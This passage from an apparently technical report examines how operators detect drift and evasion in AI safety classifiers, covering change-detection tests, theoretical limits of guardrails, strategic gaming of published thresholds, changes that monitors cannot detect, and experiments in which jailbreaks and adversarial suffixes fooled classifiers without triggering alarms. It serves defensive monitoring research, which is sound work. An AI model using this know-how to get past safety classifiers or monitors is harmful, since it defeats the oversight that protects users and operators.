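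The theorem assumes that observations are independent and that the operator knows their distribution both before and after the change. Operators don't know what a new attack will do to their signals, so they should expect a longer delay than the formula gives. However, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls Lorden's measure pessimistic because it considers the worst possible data before the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a sum at zero when the change begins, and the delays of 5 and 10 days assume this case. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) notes that the measure is appropriate when whatever causes the change takes the observations into account. This could describe an attacker who can see some of the monitor's data.

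The bound applies to a single signal, so the operator can reduce the delay by choosing a more informative one. Suppose all 80 lost blocks come from the account-access rule, which normally produces 400 blocks a day. The Poisson standard deviation of that count is 20, so the drop is 4 standard deviations instead of 1.8, and each day provides about five times as much evidence. If the new attacks get past the classifier without changing the block count, I is zero and changing the threshold will not help.

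### Comparing windows of scores

CUSUM, as used here, looks for a shift in one direction. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares recent scores with reference scores, can detect any change in the shape of their distribution. Leong turns it into an alarm in four steps:

1. Freeze the first w scores, with w = 100 or 200, as the reference.
2. Keep a sliding window of the latest w scores and recompute the KS statistic after each new one.
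3. Run 50 streams in which nothing changes through the same procedure, and record the highest value that each stream reaches.
4. Set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those maximum values.

Calibrating on the maximum over a whole stream accounts for the repeated comparisons, which a standard KS table does not do. But the calibration applies only to streams of the length tested, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows the longer the monitor runs.

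A larger window can detect smaller changes but takes longer to fill with changed traffic. For a single comparison between two samples of w scores, the usual 5% threshold is about 1.36 × √(2/w), or 0.19 for w = 100. To detect a change with a KS value of 0.08, as in the earlier example, the operator would need nearly 600 scores in each sample, and more with repeated comparisons. Once j items have arrived after the change, they make up a fraction j/w of the window. If the full change has a KS value of d and the threshold is c, the expected statistic reaches the threshold after roughly wc/d items. With a window of 1,000, a threshold of 0.1 and a change of 0.2, that is 500 items.

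The KS monitor needs no labels, so it is unaffected when labels arrive late. It is sensitive to seasonal traffic, because a reference collected on a Tuesday will differ from the scores on a Sunday. The operator can use a separate reference for each part of the cycle, or calibrate on streams that contain the whole cycle and accept a higher threshold.

Calibrating on whole sequences also works over much shorter periods. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored single answers and conversations as a model produced them. They chose one threshold to limit the chance that a safe sequence would trigger an alarm at any step. This method was competitive with more complex sequential tests and caught unsafe sequences earlier. However, their guarantee holds only if calibration data come from the same distribution as live data, which someone monitoring for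 drift cannot assume.

### Betting tests

A betting test limits the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited period. It imagines a gambler who bets that the traffic has changed. The gambler starts with wealth W_0 = 1, and after each observation the wealth becomes

W_t = W_(t−1) × [1 + λ_t (x_t − μ₀)]

Here μ₀ is the mean in the reference period. The gambler must choose the stake λ_t before seeing x_t, and must keep it small enough that the wealth cannot go negative. If the mean is still μ₀, the expression in brackets averages 1, so the bets are fair. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that if nothing has changed,

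P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

Suppose the gambler starts with wealth 1, makes fair bets, and stops on reaching 1/α. The average wealth cannot exceed 1. If the chance of reaching 1/α were greater than α, the average would be greater than α × 1/α = 1, so the chance is at most α. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every item without raising the chance of a false alarm above α.

As an example, let x_t be 1 if a request's classifier score is above the reference median and 0 otherwise, so that μ₀ = 0.5. With a stake of 0.4, the wealth is multiplied by 1.2 after a high score and by 0.8 after a low one. If 60% of scores are now above the old median, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

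0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per item. The wealth reaches 100, the threshold for α = 1%, after about 230 items. If only 55% of scores are above the median, the same stake loses slightly, while a stake of 0.2 would reach the threshold after about 920 items. Practical tests therefore adjust the stake as they go, or divide the wealth among several stakes.

A gambler with a fixed stake also loses heavily while nothing is happening. In the example, 1,000 ordinary items typically reduce the wealth to less than a hundred-millionth of its starting value. A change to 60% would then take about 1,240 items to detect instead of 230. One remedy is to start a new gambler at every item. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives the gambler who starts at item k a weight w_k and adds up the weighted wealth. There are two versions:

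- If the weights sum to at most 1, an alarm at 1/α keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm at or below α.
- If each weight may be as large as 1, an alarm at γ makes the average time to a false alarm at least γ.

In the first version, the weights must eventually become very small, so the test detects changes more slowly the longer it runs. The second version stays sensitive but, like CUSUM, will eventually give a false alarm. If the bets are likelihood ratios and every weight is 1, the sum of the wealth gives the Shiryaev–Roberts method, and taking the largest wealth instead gives CUSUM. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), each method is optimal under a different measure of delay.

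Ville's inequality requires the exact value of μ₀, but an operator has only an estimate. Leong used the mean of 500 reference scores, so the guarantee in those tests is approximate. The estimation error matters more on a busy service. If the operator estimates the median from 500 scores, 52% of ordinary scores could easily lie above it. A gambler with the best stake for that discrepancy would reach a wealth of 100 after about 5,800 items, which the invented service receives in under ten minutes. At that volume, almost any test for "no change at all" will soon detect some difference, but the operator needs to know whether errors have increased enough to matter.

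### Tracking errors with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly for an increase in errors. The operator chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The average loss is called the risk, and with this choice it equals one minus adherence. The operator also chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase it is willing to ignore. The procedure is as follows:

1. Label a sample from the reference period and compute an upper confidence bound U on its risk.
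2. As labels for current traffic arrive, compute a lower confidence bound L_t on the current risk. The method must keep the bound valid at all times together, and betting tests provide one way to do so.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

If U is wrong with probability at most δ_S, and L_t is ever wrong with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The method requires a bounded loss and independent observations, but no assumption about how the traffic changes. A new mix of requests justifies an alarm only if it makes the system wrong more often.

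In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a digit-recognition model images that they had blurred, shifted or covered with zigzags. They set the tolerated rise in the error rate at ten percentage points. Only the shifted images consistently raised the error rate by more than that, although shifting was arguably the mildest of the changes to a human eye.

The method is much less useful for rare violations. If the operator labels 1,000 passed items from the reference period and finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still about 0.3%, or 150 times the invented service's true rate. Mistaken blocks are easier to track because they make up about half of all blocks.

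Late labels do not invalidate the guarantee, because the operator can process them in batches when they arrive, but they add directly to the detection delay. If reviewers take a week, the earliest possible alarm comes a week late. A more serious problem arises if difficult items take longer to review than easy ones. The first labels to arrive then come mostly from easy items and make the system look more accurate than it is, even if the operator sampled the traffic at random.

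When traffic keeps changing, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a recent failure. Suppose the system is wrong on 1% of items for 100 days and on 3% after that, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The average does not pass 2% for another 100 days, however many items the operator labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at each observation and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows, for a related method, that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

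Seasonal changes in traffic cause no trouble if the error rate stays within the tolerance. But if the chatbot makes more mistakes every December because people ask about gift-card scams, the test may raise an alarm because the error rate has exceeded the tolerance, even though nothing new has gone wrong. A reference sample from the previous December would help, but a new service doesn't have one.

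### Tracking errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the current labels with a second model that estimates the size of the first model's error on each item. They use labelled reference data to choose two thresholds, one for what counts as a high error and one for what the estimator should flag. They search for the pair that catches the most high errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

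The operator can then count flagged items in current traffic and subtract the false flags it would expect from the reference period. Averaged over the traffic so far,

P(high error) ≥ P(flagged and high error) = P(flagged) − P(flagged and low error)

The last term is unknown without current labels. Amoukou and colleagues assume that it is no larger than in the reference period, which gives a lower bound on high errors:

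P(high error) ≥ P(flagged) − P_ref(flagged and low error)

The alarm again compares a lower bound for current traffic with an upper bound for the reference period. Under this assumption, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level.

The estimator doesn't have to be very accurate, because it only needs to separate high errors from low ones. On four datasets covering housing, bicycle hire, credit and health, the researchers created thousands of shifts by bringing back groups that they had largely removed from the training data. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its detections were false. A simpler method, which put estimated errors into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, detected 67%, and 41% of its detections were false. Both methods detected a smaller share of natural shifts. When models that predicted income in one US state received data from other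 states and years, the new method detected 48% of harmful shifts and the simpler one detected 1%.

Ordinary changes in what users ask could violate the assumption in a safety service. During a news story about hacking, for example, thousands of harmless questions might resemble the classifier's past mistakes. The estimator would flag them, the false flags would exceed their reference rate, and the operator could get a false alarm. A regular seasonal topic could have the same effect if the reference data did not include it.

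The guarantee limits only false alarms. The method can miss high errors that the estimator fails to flag, because the first inequality in the derivation drops them. If a new attack looks ordinary to both the classifier and the estimator, all its violations fall into that group. The method also cannot detect a change in the right answer to an unchanged request, as in the banking example, because the estimator gives the same text the same estimate. Labels that arrive late still let the operator check whether the assumption held.

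### Adapting to harmless changes

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to keep the speed of betting tests while avoiding alarms for harmless changes in traffic. Their method starts by giving each labelled item a score v for how badly the model's prediction fits the correct answer. It then ranks the new item's score among n scores, including its own:

p = (number of scores above v + u × number of scores equal to v) / n

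The random number u, drawn between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, this "conformal p-value" is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A gambler can therefore bet on it without knowing the distribution of the scores. Prinster and colleagues split the gambler's wealth over three bets, each of which multiplies its share by 1 + e(p − 0.5), with e equal to −1, 0 or 1. The bet with e = −1 increases the wealth if the model starts making unusually bad predictions. Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false alarm.

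An ordinary test of this kind reacts to any change, including harmless ones. WATCH therefore gives more weight to reference items that resemble current traffic. In principle, the weight of an item x is g(x)/f(x), its probability in current traffic divided by its probability in the reference period. A classifier trained to distinguish reference items from current ones estimates this ratio. With the right weights, a change in the mix of inputs does not produce unusual p-values if the correct answer for each input stays the same.

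A second betting test monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH begins to adjust the weights. The two tests together suggest a cause:

| Input test | Main test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | A change in traffic that the weights have corrected for |
| Detects a change | Alarm | A change in traffic too large to correct for |
| No change | Alarm | A change in the right answers |

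The ordinary test raised unnecessary alarms on medical-expenditure data with a harmless change in the mix of patients, and the weighted one did not. Prinster and colleagues compared the delay in detecting changed answers on three datasets. With the chance of ever giving a false alarm set at 1%, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 items, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 to 803. The gap was much smaller between the versions that control the average time between false alarms. WATCH took 102 to 156 items and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 111 to 193, with practically no difference on one dataset. None of these datasets involved a safety classifier.

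The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are exactly right. If they are wrong, the main test may raise an alarm even though the system is no worse than before. Requests unlike any in the reference period are especially difficult, because the reference data contain nothing similar to reweight. If traffic follows a weekly cycle, weights learned on weekdays will also be wrong on Saturday until the estimator adjusts.

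The theory also requires that, given the unordered collection of past items, the next item does not depend on the order in which they arrived. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition, and Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem after finding a counterexample with three observations. They state that their practical test and experiments are unaffected. Live attacks could break the condition. When a jailbreak appears on a forum and users copy it for a few days, the next request depends on which requests arrived recently.

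The main test needs the correct answer to compute each score, so late labels delay it. The input test can continue without labels. Until the labels arrive, the operator would see a change in traffic without knowing whether it was harmful.

Adaptation can also hide a growing attack on a safety service. Suppose the reference period contains a few examples of an attack that the classifier usually misses, and this attack gradually becomes common. The correct answers have not changed, so WATCH can give those examples more weight and raise no alarm. This is reasonable in the original setting, because the same weights widen the model's prediction intervals and keep them reliable. A safety classifier with a fixed blocking threshold gets no such correction, so the number of missed violations would keep rising without an alarm.

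## Theory of adaptation: what no fixed rule set or monitor can guarantee

The tests in the previous section assume that traffic changes independently of the rules. But people trying to get past the rules choose what to change, often after seeing how the service responded to earlier attempts. Recent papers use the theory of computation to examine whether any fixed set of rules could withstand every such attempt. Older work in machine learning models the service and its attackers as players in a game. A short probability argument also shows which changes a monitor cannot detect, whoever causes them.

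### An argument from Gödel

Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. NIST announced it as a proof that every AI system has some prompt that will make it break its rules, even if nobody has found that prompt yet.

The argument has three premises:

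- A policy deems some prompts unacceptable, and the system blocks them. Call the set of these prompts Γ.
- Everything an AI system does is computation, so a guardrail can be modelled as a checker: a program that takes a statement T and a proposed proof, and accepts only if T is true and the proof is valid.
- Prompts can have any length, and every unacceptable prompt has longer variants that are also unacceptable, so Γ is infinite.

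Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev borrows a version that Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs:

1. Choose a number n. For a prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many prompts.
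3. Write a program that goes through every x in Γ and every possible proof, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes up about log₂ n bits.
4. For large n, this program is much shorter than n bits. If it ever output an x, that x would have a short program and T would be false. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of T, even for the prompts that make T true.

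For example, if n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits. With a fixed part of 10,000 bits, the search program is 10,020 bits long, far short of a million. Vassilev concludes from the existence of unprovable truths that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem extends this conclusion to real systems, which limit prompt length.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

Chaitin's result is well established, but it doesn't imply that some prompt must get past a filter. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output x, and a filter can block x without knowing that length. No prompt can evade a service that blocks every prompt, yet there are still true statements about program length that the service's checker cannot prove. The same is true of a filter that searches for exactly the words its policy forbids.

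The definition of Γ creates another gap in Vassilev's proof. Γ contains the prompts that the system blocks, so every x in the proof is an attack that failed. The proof doesn't define the prompts that the system should block or show that at least one of them lies outside Γ, and a proof of evasion would have to do both.

The version for limited prompts has a further problem. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a table could list the right verdict for each. Nobody could build such a table in practice, but the theorem is about what is possible in principle. In one of the proof's two cases, T is false for every prompt in Γ. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker cannot prove T, but the theorem requires a true statement.

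*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses the same measure of program length and reaches a narrower conclusion. A verifier that never makes a false claim cannot certify every compliant case once the cases become complex enough. This result concerns compliant cases that go uncertified, so it does not show that any violation gets through.

NIST's statement may nevertheless be true of every chatbot on the market. The evidence for it is empirical and includes the public competition that Vassilev cites, in which attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate.

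### When exact enforcement is possible

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They conclude that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right verdict in finite time.

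One direction is immediate, because a guard can run that algorithm. For the other, suppose an exact guard exists. To find out whether a text w is forbidden, someone can try prompts and random seeds in order until the model produces w, then run the guard on that prompt and output. This procedure always finishes, so it decides the policy.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would perform a harmful action, because that algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. A ban on such programs is therefore undecidable, unlike a list of banned phrases. A guard can still block every output that an undecidable policy forbids, but only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones.

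*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines an AI agent that writes programs. Checking software reads each program and decides whether it may run, using one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a computer can verify. The table gives the results for three requirements.

| Requirement | Can certificates identify every violation? | Can certificates identify every compliant program? |
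|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

A record of the program performing the forbidden action proves that it violated the first requirement, but no record of good behaviour so far proves that it never will. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved.

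For any rulebook of n bits that never approves an unsafe program, there is a safe program of about n bits that it fails to approve. This program searches for a certificate from the rulebook that it is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, and the rulebook never approves unsafe programs. So no such certificate exists, and the program searches forever without performing the forbidden action.

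The finite-rulebook theorem shows that some safe programs never get approval, which is over-blocking. It does not support the claim that some attack always succeeds. An operator that runs only approved programs lets no violation through, but refuses some harmless work.

Real services limit how long a program can run, and under a time limit all of these questions can be decided. However, Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program for the whole limit. Franco and Gershenson (2026) find a similar pattern in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. No guardrail can block exactly the programs that behave like a given dangerous one, and a finite blacklist always omits some of them. An agent's safety becomes decidable under limits on memory and running time, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody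 knows an efficient method for problems in that class.

Checking actions as they happen can avoid the difficulty. Amer and colleagues show that software can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. An operator could therefore guarantee that a coding agent never issues a particular deletion command. The guarantee covers only the listed commands, and someone still has to decide which commands to list.

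### Existence, difficulty and harm

Even a valid proof that a failing prompt exists would not show an operator how serious the risk is. If an attacker tries a million random prompts a day and one in 10¹² gets past the filter, the first success takes about 2,700 years on average. If one in 2,000 gets past, it takes about three minutes. Real attackers do not pick prompts at random, so an operator can learn which case it faces only by testing.

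Pérez-Acle's simulations show how far the worst case can differ from the usual one. Of 2.2 million random short programs, 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps wrongly permitted up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a 128-step test permitted none of them. Every checker that used less than the full time limit failed against a program written to defeat it. The percentages do not apply to a deployed service, because random programs are not a sample of what AI agents write.

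Amer and colleagues also point out that, for any fixed distribution of outputs, a guard can block every forbidden output while wrongly blocking permitted ones as rarely as desired. It can do this by allowing a long but finite list of common permitted outputs and blocking everything else. Undecidability therefore sets no lower limit on the average error rate in ordinary use.

A low average error does not limit the damage from adversaries, though. If an adversary sends a share α of requests, succeeds with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time, then

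expected loss per request ≥ α σ λ

In the invented service, α is 0.1% and σ is 2%. If each success costs a victim $500, the loss is one cent per request, or $10,000 a day. If adversaries learn to succeed half the time, the daily loss rises to $250,000, even if the classifier performs as well as before on everyone else's requests.

### Adaptation as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game in which both sides pay costs. The spammer can change features of a message, each at a price, and makes the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through if the gain exceeds the price. The filter then takes those changes into account. If A(x) is the form in which the adversary sends a violating item x, the filter should use

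P(x′ | violation) = Σ P(x | violation), summed over all x with A(x) = x′

An item that would have been harmless before adaptation may therefore be suspicious afterwards, because violators now produce items like it. In the researchers' spam experiments, a filter that anticipated the changes greatly outperformed an ordinary one. Their model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, but an operator can only guess the violators' costs.

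Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, had the operator move first by publishing its rule f. A person with features x then chooses the features x′ that maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the benefit of the resulting decision and c is the cost of changing from x to x′. The operator tries to choose the f that gives the most correct decisions after everyone has responded. For one family of cost functions, the researchers found an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For cost functions in general, they proved that even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method probably does not exist.

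### What happens when a threshold becomes public

The invented service blocks requests that score above 0.8. Suppose it publishes this threshold and shows people the score of each request. A violator gains $10 from an answer, and lowering a request's score by 0.01 costs $1 in effort. A violator whose request scores up to 0.9 can therefore afford to lower it to 0.8 and get an answer.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 violations a day score below 0.8, 280 score between 0.8 and 0.9, and 700 score above 0.9. After publication, the 280 move below the threshold, and missed violations rise from 20 to 300.

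The operator could respond by lowering the threshold to 0.7. In the earlier audit example, about 10,000 passed requests scored just below 0.8, including 16 violations. If they all scored above 0.7, the outcomes are as follows:

| Per day | Missed violations | Violations caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.8, not published | 20 | 980 | 999 |
| Threshold 0.8, published | 300 | 700 | 999 |
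| Threshold 0.7, published | 20 | 980 | 10,983 |

The lower threshold restores the old catch rate because it is stricter by exactly the amount that violators can lower their scores. The 16 violators who score just below 0.8 now bring their scores under 0.7 and still get through. But the service blocks eleven times as many harmless requests as before. If harmless users also knew the threshold and could lower their scores by the same amount, the additional 9,984 could get through too, but they would have to reword their requests because of a change the operator made in response to other people.

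Such a crude response to the threshold is easy to notice. Total blocks fall by 280 a day, which is 6.3 standard deviations if the only variation is Poisson noise. The CUSUM alarm from the previous section would typically go off on the first day. The adapted requests also cluster. If 1,000 requests a day normally score between 0.79 and 0.80, adding the 280 makes about 22% of the requests in that band violations. Reviewers who read the whole band would find them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would probably miss the cluster, because 280 requests in a million barely change it.

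### Retraining against people who respond

An operator that retrains its classifier on last month's attacks changes next month's attacks. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this by letting the data distribution D(θ) depend on the deployed rule θ. The operator's real objective is the average loss under the distribution that its own rule produces:

risk(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)]

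Retraining usually optimises something else, because it fits a new rule to data that the old rule produced. If repeated retraining converges, it reaches a stable point, which is a rule that best fits the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule.

Take an operator that sets its threshold each month at 0.2 below the average score of last month's violations. Suppose that under a threshold of θ, violators adjust until their average score is 0.5 + 0.5θ. The next threshold is then

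θ_(t+1) = 0.3 + 0.5 θ_t

Starting from 0.8, the thresholds are 0.7, 0.65, 0.625, approaching 0.6. If violators responded twice as strongly, with an average score of 0.1 + θ, the threshold would fall by 0.1 every month until the service blocked nearly everything. The example uses squared error, which meets the conditions of the theorem. The theorem does not guarantee convergence for an ordinary blocking threshold, because counting right and wrong verdicts does not meet those conditions.

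A stable point can still perform poorly. At a threshold of 0.6, this month's traffic looks like last month's and retraining changes nothing, but the service may be blocking many more harmless requests than it did at 0.8. If the operator took its reference period from this stage, the monitor would treat the poor performance as normal.

### Changes that a monitor cannot detect

Let M_1, M_2, … be everything that a monitor records, such as daily block counts, score distributions and audit results. The monitor raises an alarm by day n if the record so far falls in some set A_n of suspicious histories. Suppose a change in traffic leaves the joint distribution of the whole record as it was. Then, for every n,

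P_change(alarm by day n) = P_change[(M_1, …, M_n) ∈ A_n] = P_0[(M_1, …, M_n) ∈ A_n] = P_0(alarm by day n)

where P_0 is the probability with no change. The monitor raises alarms exactly as often as it would if nothing had happened. If a betting test limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 1%, the chance that it ever detects this change is also at most 1%. A cleverer test on the same record cannot help, because the argument applies to every choice of A_n.

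Suppose that publishing the threshold also attracts more violators, so that attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,400 a day with the same mix of original scores. The 70% with original scores above 0.9, or 980 a day, are still blocked. The service blocks 1,979 requests a day in total, as it did before publication, but missed violations have risen from 20 to 420 a day. With Poisson arrivals, the daily block count has the same distribution as in the reference period, so a CUSUM alarm on it still goes off about once in 18 years.

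A change that doesn't show up in one signal can be obvious in another. In this example, a count of requests scoring just below 0.8 would rise by nearly 400 a day. Checking each signal's distribution separately can also miss a change. If two classifiers normally give high scores to the same requests but start giving them to different ones, both score distributions may stay the same while the number of disagreements rises.

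Exact invisibility is rare, but a small change can come close to it. Let d_n be the total variation distance between the distributions of the record with and without the change, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of histories. Since A_n is one such set,

P_change(alarm by day n) ≤ P_0(alarm by day n) + d_n

### Gaming that satisfies every measurement

Gaming comes closest to being invisible, because it can leave even the audit results unchanged. Suppose 40,000 people a day tell the chatbot that they have lost access to their own account, and 200 of them are thieves whose conversations read just like the honest ones. Classifier scores, audit results and complaints all look normal. The operator cares whether strangers are getting into other people's accounts, and all three measurements are proxies for that.

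Auditors told to judge by purpose cannot do so when thieves and honest users write the same text. For any of these conversations, the best possible estimate of the chance that it comes from a thief is 200 in 40,000, or 0.5%. The operator can help all 40,000 people, including the thieves, or refuse them all, including 39,800 honest users. The theorems about guards do not cover this problem because they treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts or programs, while here the same text is a legitimate request from one person and an attempted theft from another. More computing power would not help, because the missing fact is who owns the account.

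Now suppose the number of thieves doubles to 400. The number of these requests rises by 200, but if ordinary events make it vary by 5% from day to day, its standard deviation is 2,000 and the shift is only 0.1 standard deviations. For independent, normally distributed counts and a shift of δ standard deviations,

d_n = 2Φ(δ√n / 2) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After 30 days, d_n is 0.22. No test on the daily count can raise the chance of an alarm in that month by more than 22 percentage points, during which time the thieves would have made 6,000 additional requests. Even an alarm would show only that more people were asking for help with their accounts.

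To do better, the operator needs information from outside the conversation. It could ask the email provider to confirm that the user owns the account, or compare its logs with later reports of stolen accounts. Either measure adds evidence that differs between thieves and honest users.

### Raising the cost of evasion

Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works. In NIST's announcement, he recommends that operators constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This advice does not depend on the theorem, and operators can estimate how much several common measures contribute to that aim.

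A rate limit slows the search. If one attempt in 2,000 succeeds and each account gets 20 attempts a day, an attacker needs 100 account-days on average. At $5 per account-day, the search costs $500. If each use of the successful prompt is worth $1, the attacker profits only after 500 uses, so the attack loses money if the operator notices and repairs the weakness after 300. But a $500 search cost will not deter someone for whom a single success is worth a million dollars.

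Randomised audits prevent people from knowing which requests a reviewer will read. If the operator audits each passed request with probability a, and reviewers recognise a share r of violations, the chance that k violations all go unnoticed is

(1 − ar)^k

If reviewers audit 1% of requests (a = 1%) and recognise every violation they read (r = 1), the chance that they miss all the violations is 37% for 100 violations and 5% for 300. For the invented service, auditing 1% means reading about 10,000 requests a day, which takes about 167 hours at a minute each. If the violations read exactly like legitimate requests, r is zero and reviewers never recognise them. Randomness also doesn't remove the limits on exact enforcement. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, every randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

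Undisclosed checks make it harder to adjust a request in advance to evade them, but each refusal reveals something about the check that caused it. The operator can keep a check secret for longer by recording matches and acting on them later, although violations get through in the meantime. Secrecy also makes it harder for wrongly blocked users to work out what went wrong and appeal.

Using several independent checks can make evasion much harder. If an attack has a 10% chance of getting past each of three checks and the checks fail independently, it has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. If they all fail on the same requests, which is plausible for models trained on similar data, the chance is still 10%. In Leong's tests, the second classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that had fooled the first, even though those attacks had not targeted the second. Only experiments can show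 how often an attacker would succeed by targeting every check at once.

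## Experiments on detecting constructed drift

In an experiment on constructed drift, a researcher changes the traffic or the model at a chosen moment and measures how long a monitor takes to react. Operators can rarely measure this on a live service, because they seldom know when a real attack began. But a constructed change may look little like a real one. Leong ran 800 such experiments with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) alarm described earlier, which goes off when recent classifier scores differ too much from a frozen reference sample.

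### Eight hundred runs with a known starting point

The runs covered four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models that Leong fine-tuned on public safety data. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models about a hundred times larger. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

- harmful prompts that another language model had reworded
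- harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore
- harmful passages inside long conversations
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes

Leong tested every combination of classifier and prompt type with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, 100 and 200 scores. Each run also had a control stream of 500 harmless prompts. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and the control stream stayed quiet. By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%.

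The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. In 68 of them the alarm went off before the change, and in 45 it went off on the control stream (seven runs had both problems). Every changed stream set off an alarm.

The alarm came an average of 39.7 items after the change with the 100-score window and 45.6 items after with the 200-score window. The table gives the mean delay over both window sizes, rounded to whole items.

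| Classifier | Reworded | Singlish | Long conversations | Public jailbreaks | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The monitors on the two large models took two to three times as long as the others to react to reworded prompts, but DeBERTa's was the slowest on suffixes, so an operator who tunes an alarm on one classifier can't assume the settings will suit another. It is unclear how much the pairing of classifier and drift type matters. It explains 18.6% of the variance in delay among the 694 successful runs, but only 2% to 3% if failed runs are counted as very long delays.

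### Why an alarm does not mean lost accuracy

Every prompt in these streams was harmless before item 500, and most were harmful afterwards. A perfect classifier would score the first group near 0 and the second near 1, so the score distribution would change as much as possible. With a window of 100 and the threshold of 0.29 that Leong calibrated for DeBERTa in one test, the alarm would go off after about 30 harmful prompts. DeBERTa's measured delays of 24 to 37 items are close to that. The alarms may therefore have shown mainly that the classifiers could still recognise harmful prompts.

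When a classifier failed, its monitor usually raised no alarm. Leong collected 22 prompts whose suffixes had made DeBERTa score them as safe, and put them into a stream of harmless traffic. DeBERTa's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the prompts scored about 0.01, as harmless prompts do. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, gave most of the same prompts high scores, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All these runs reused the 22 prompts, so they do not give a reliable detection rate. The test software also cut texts to 1,000 characters, which removed the suffix from four of the prompts.

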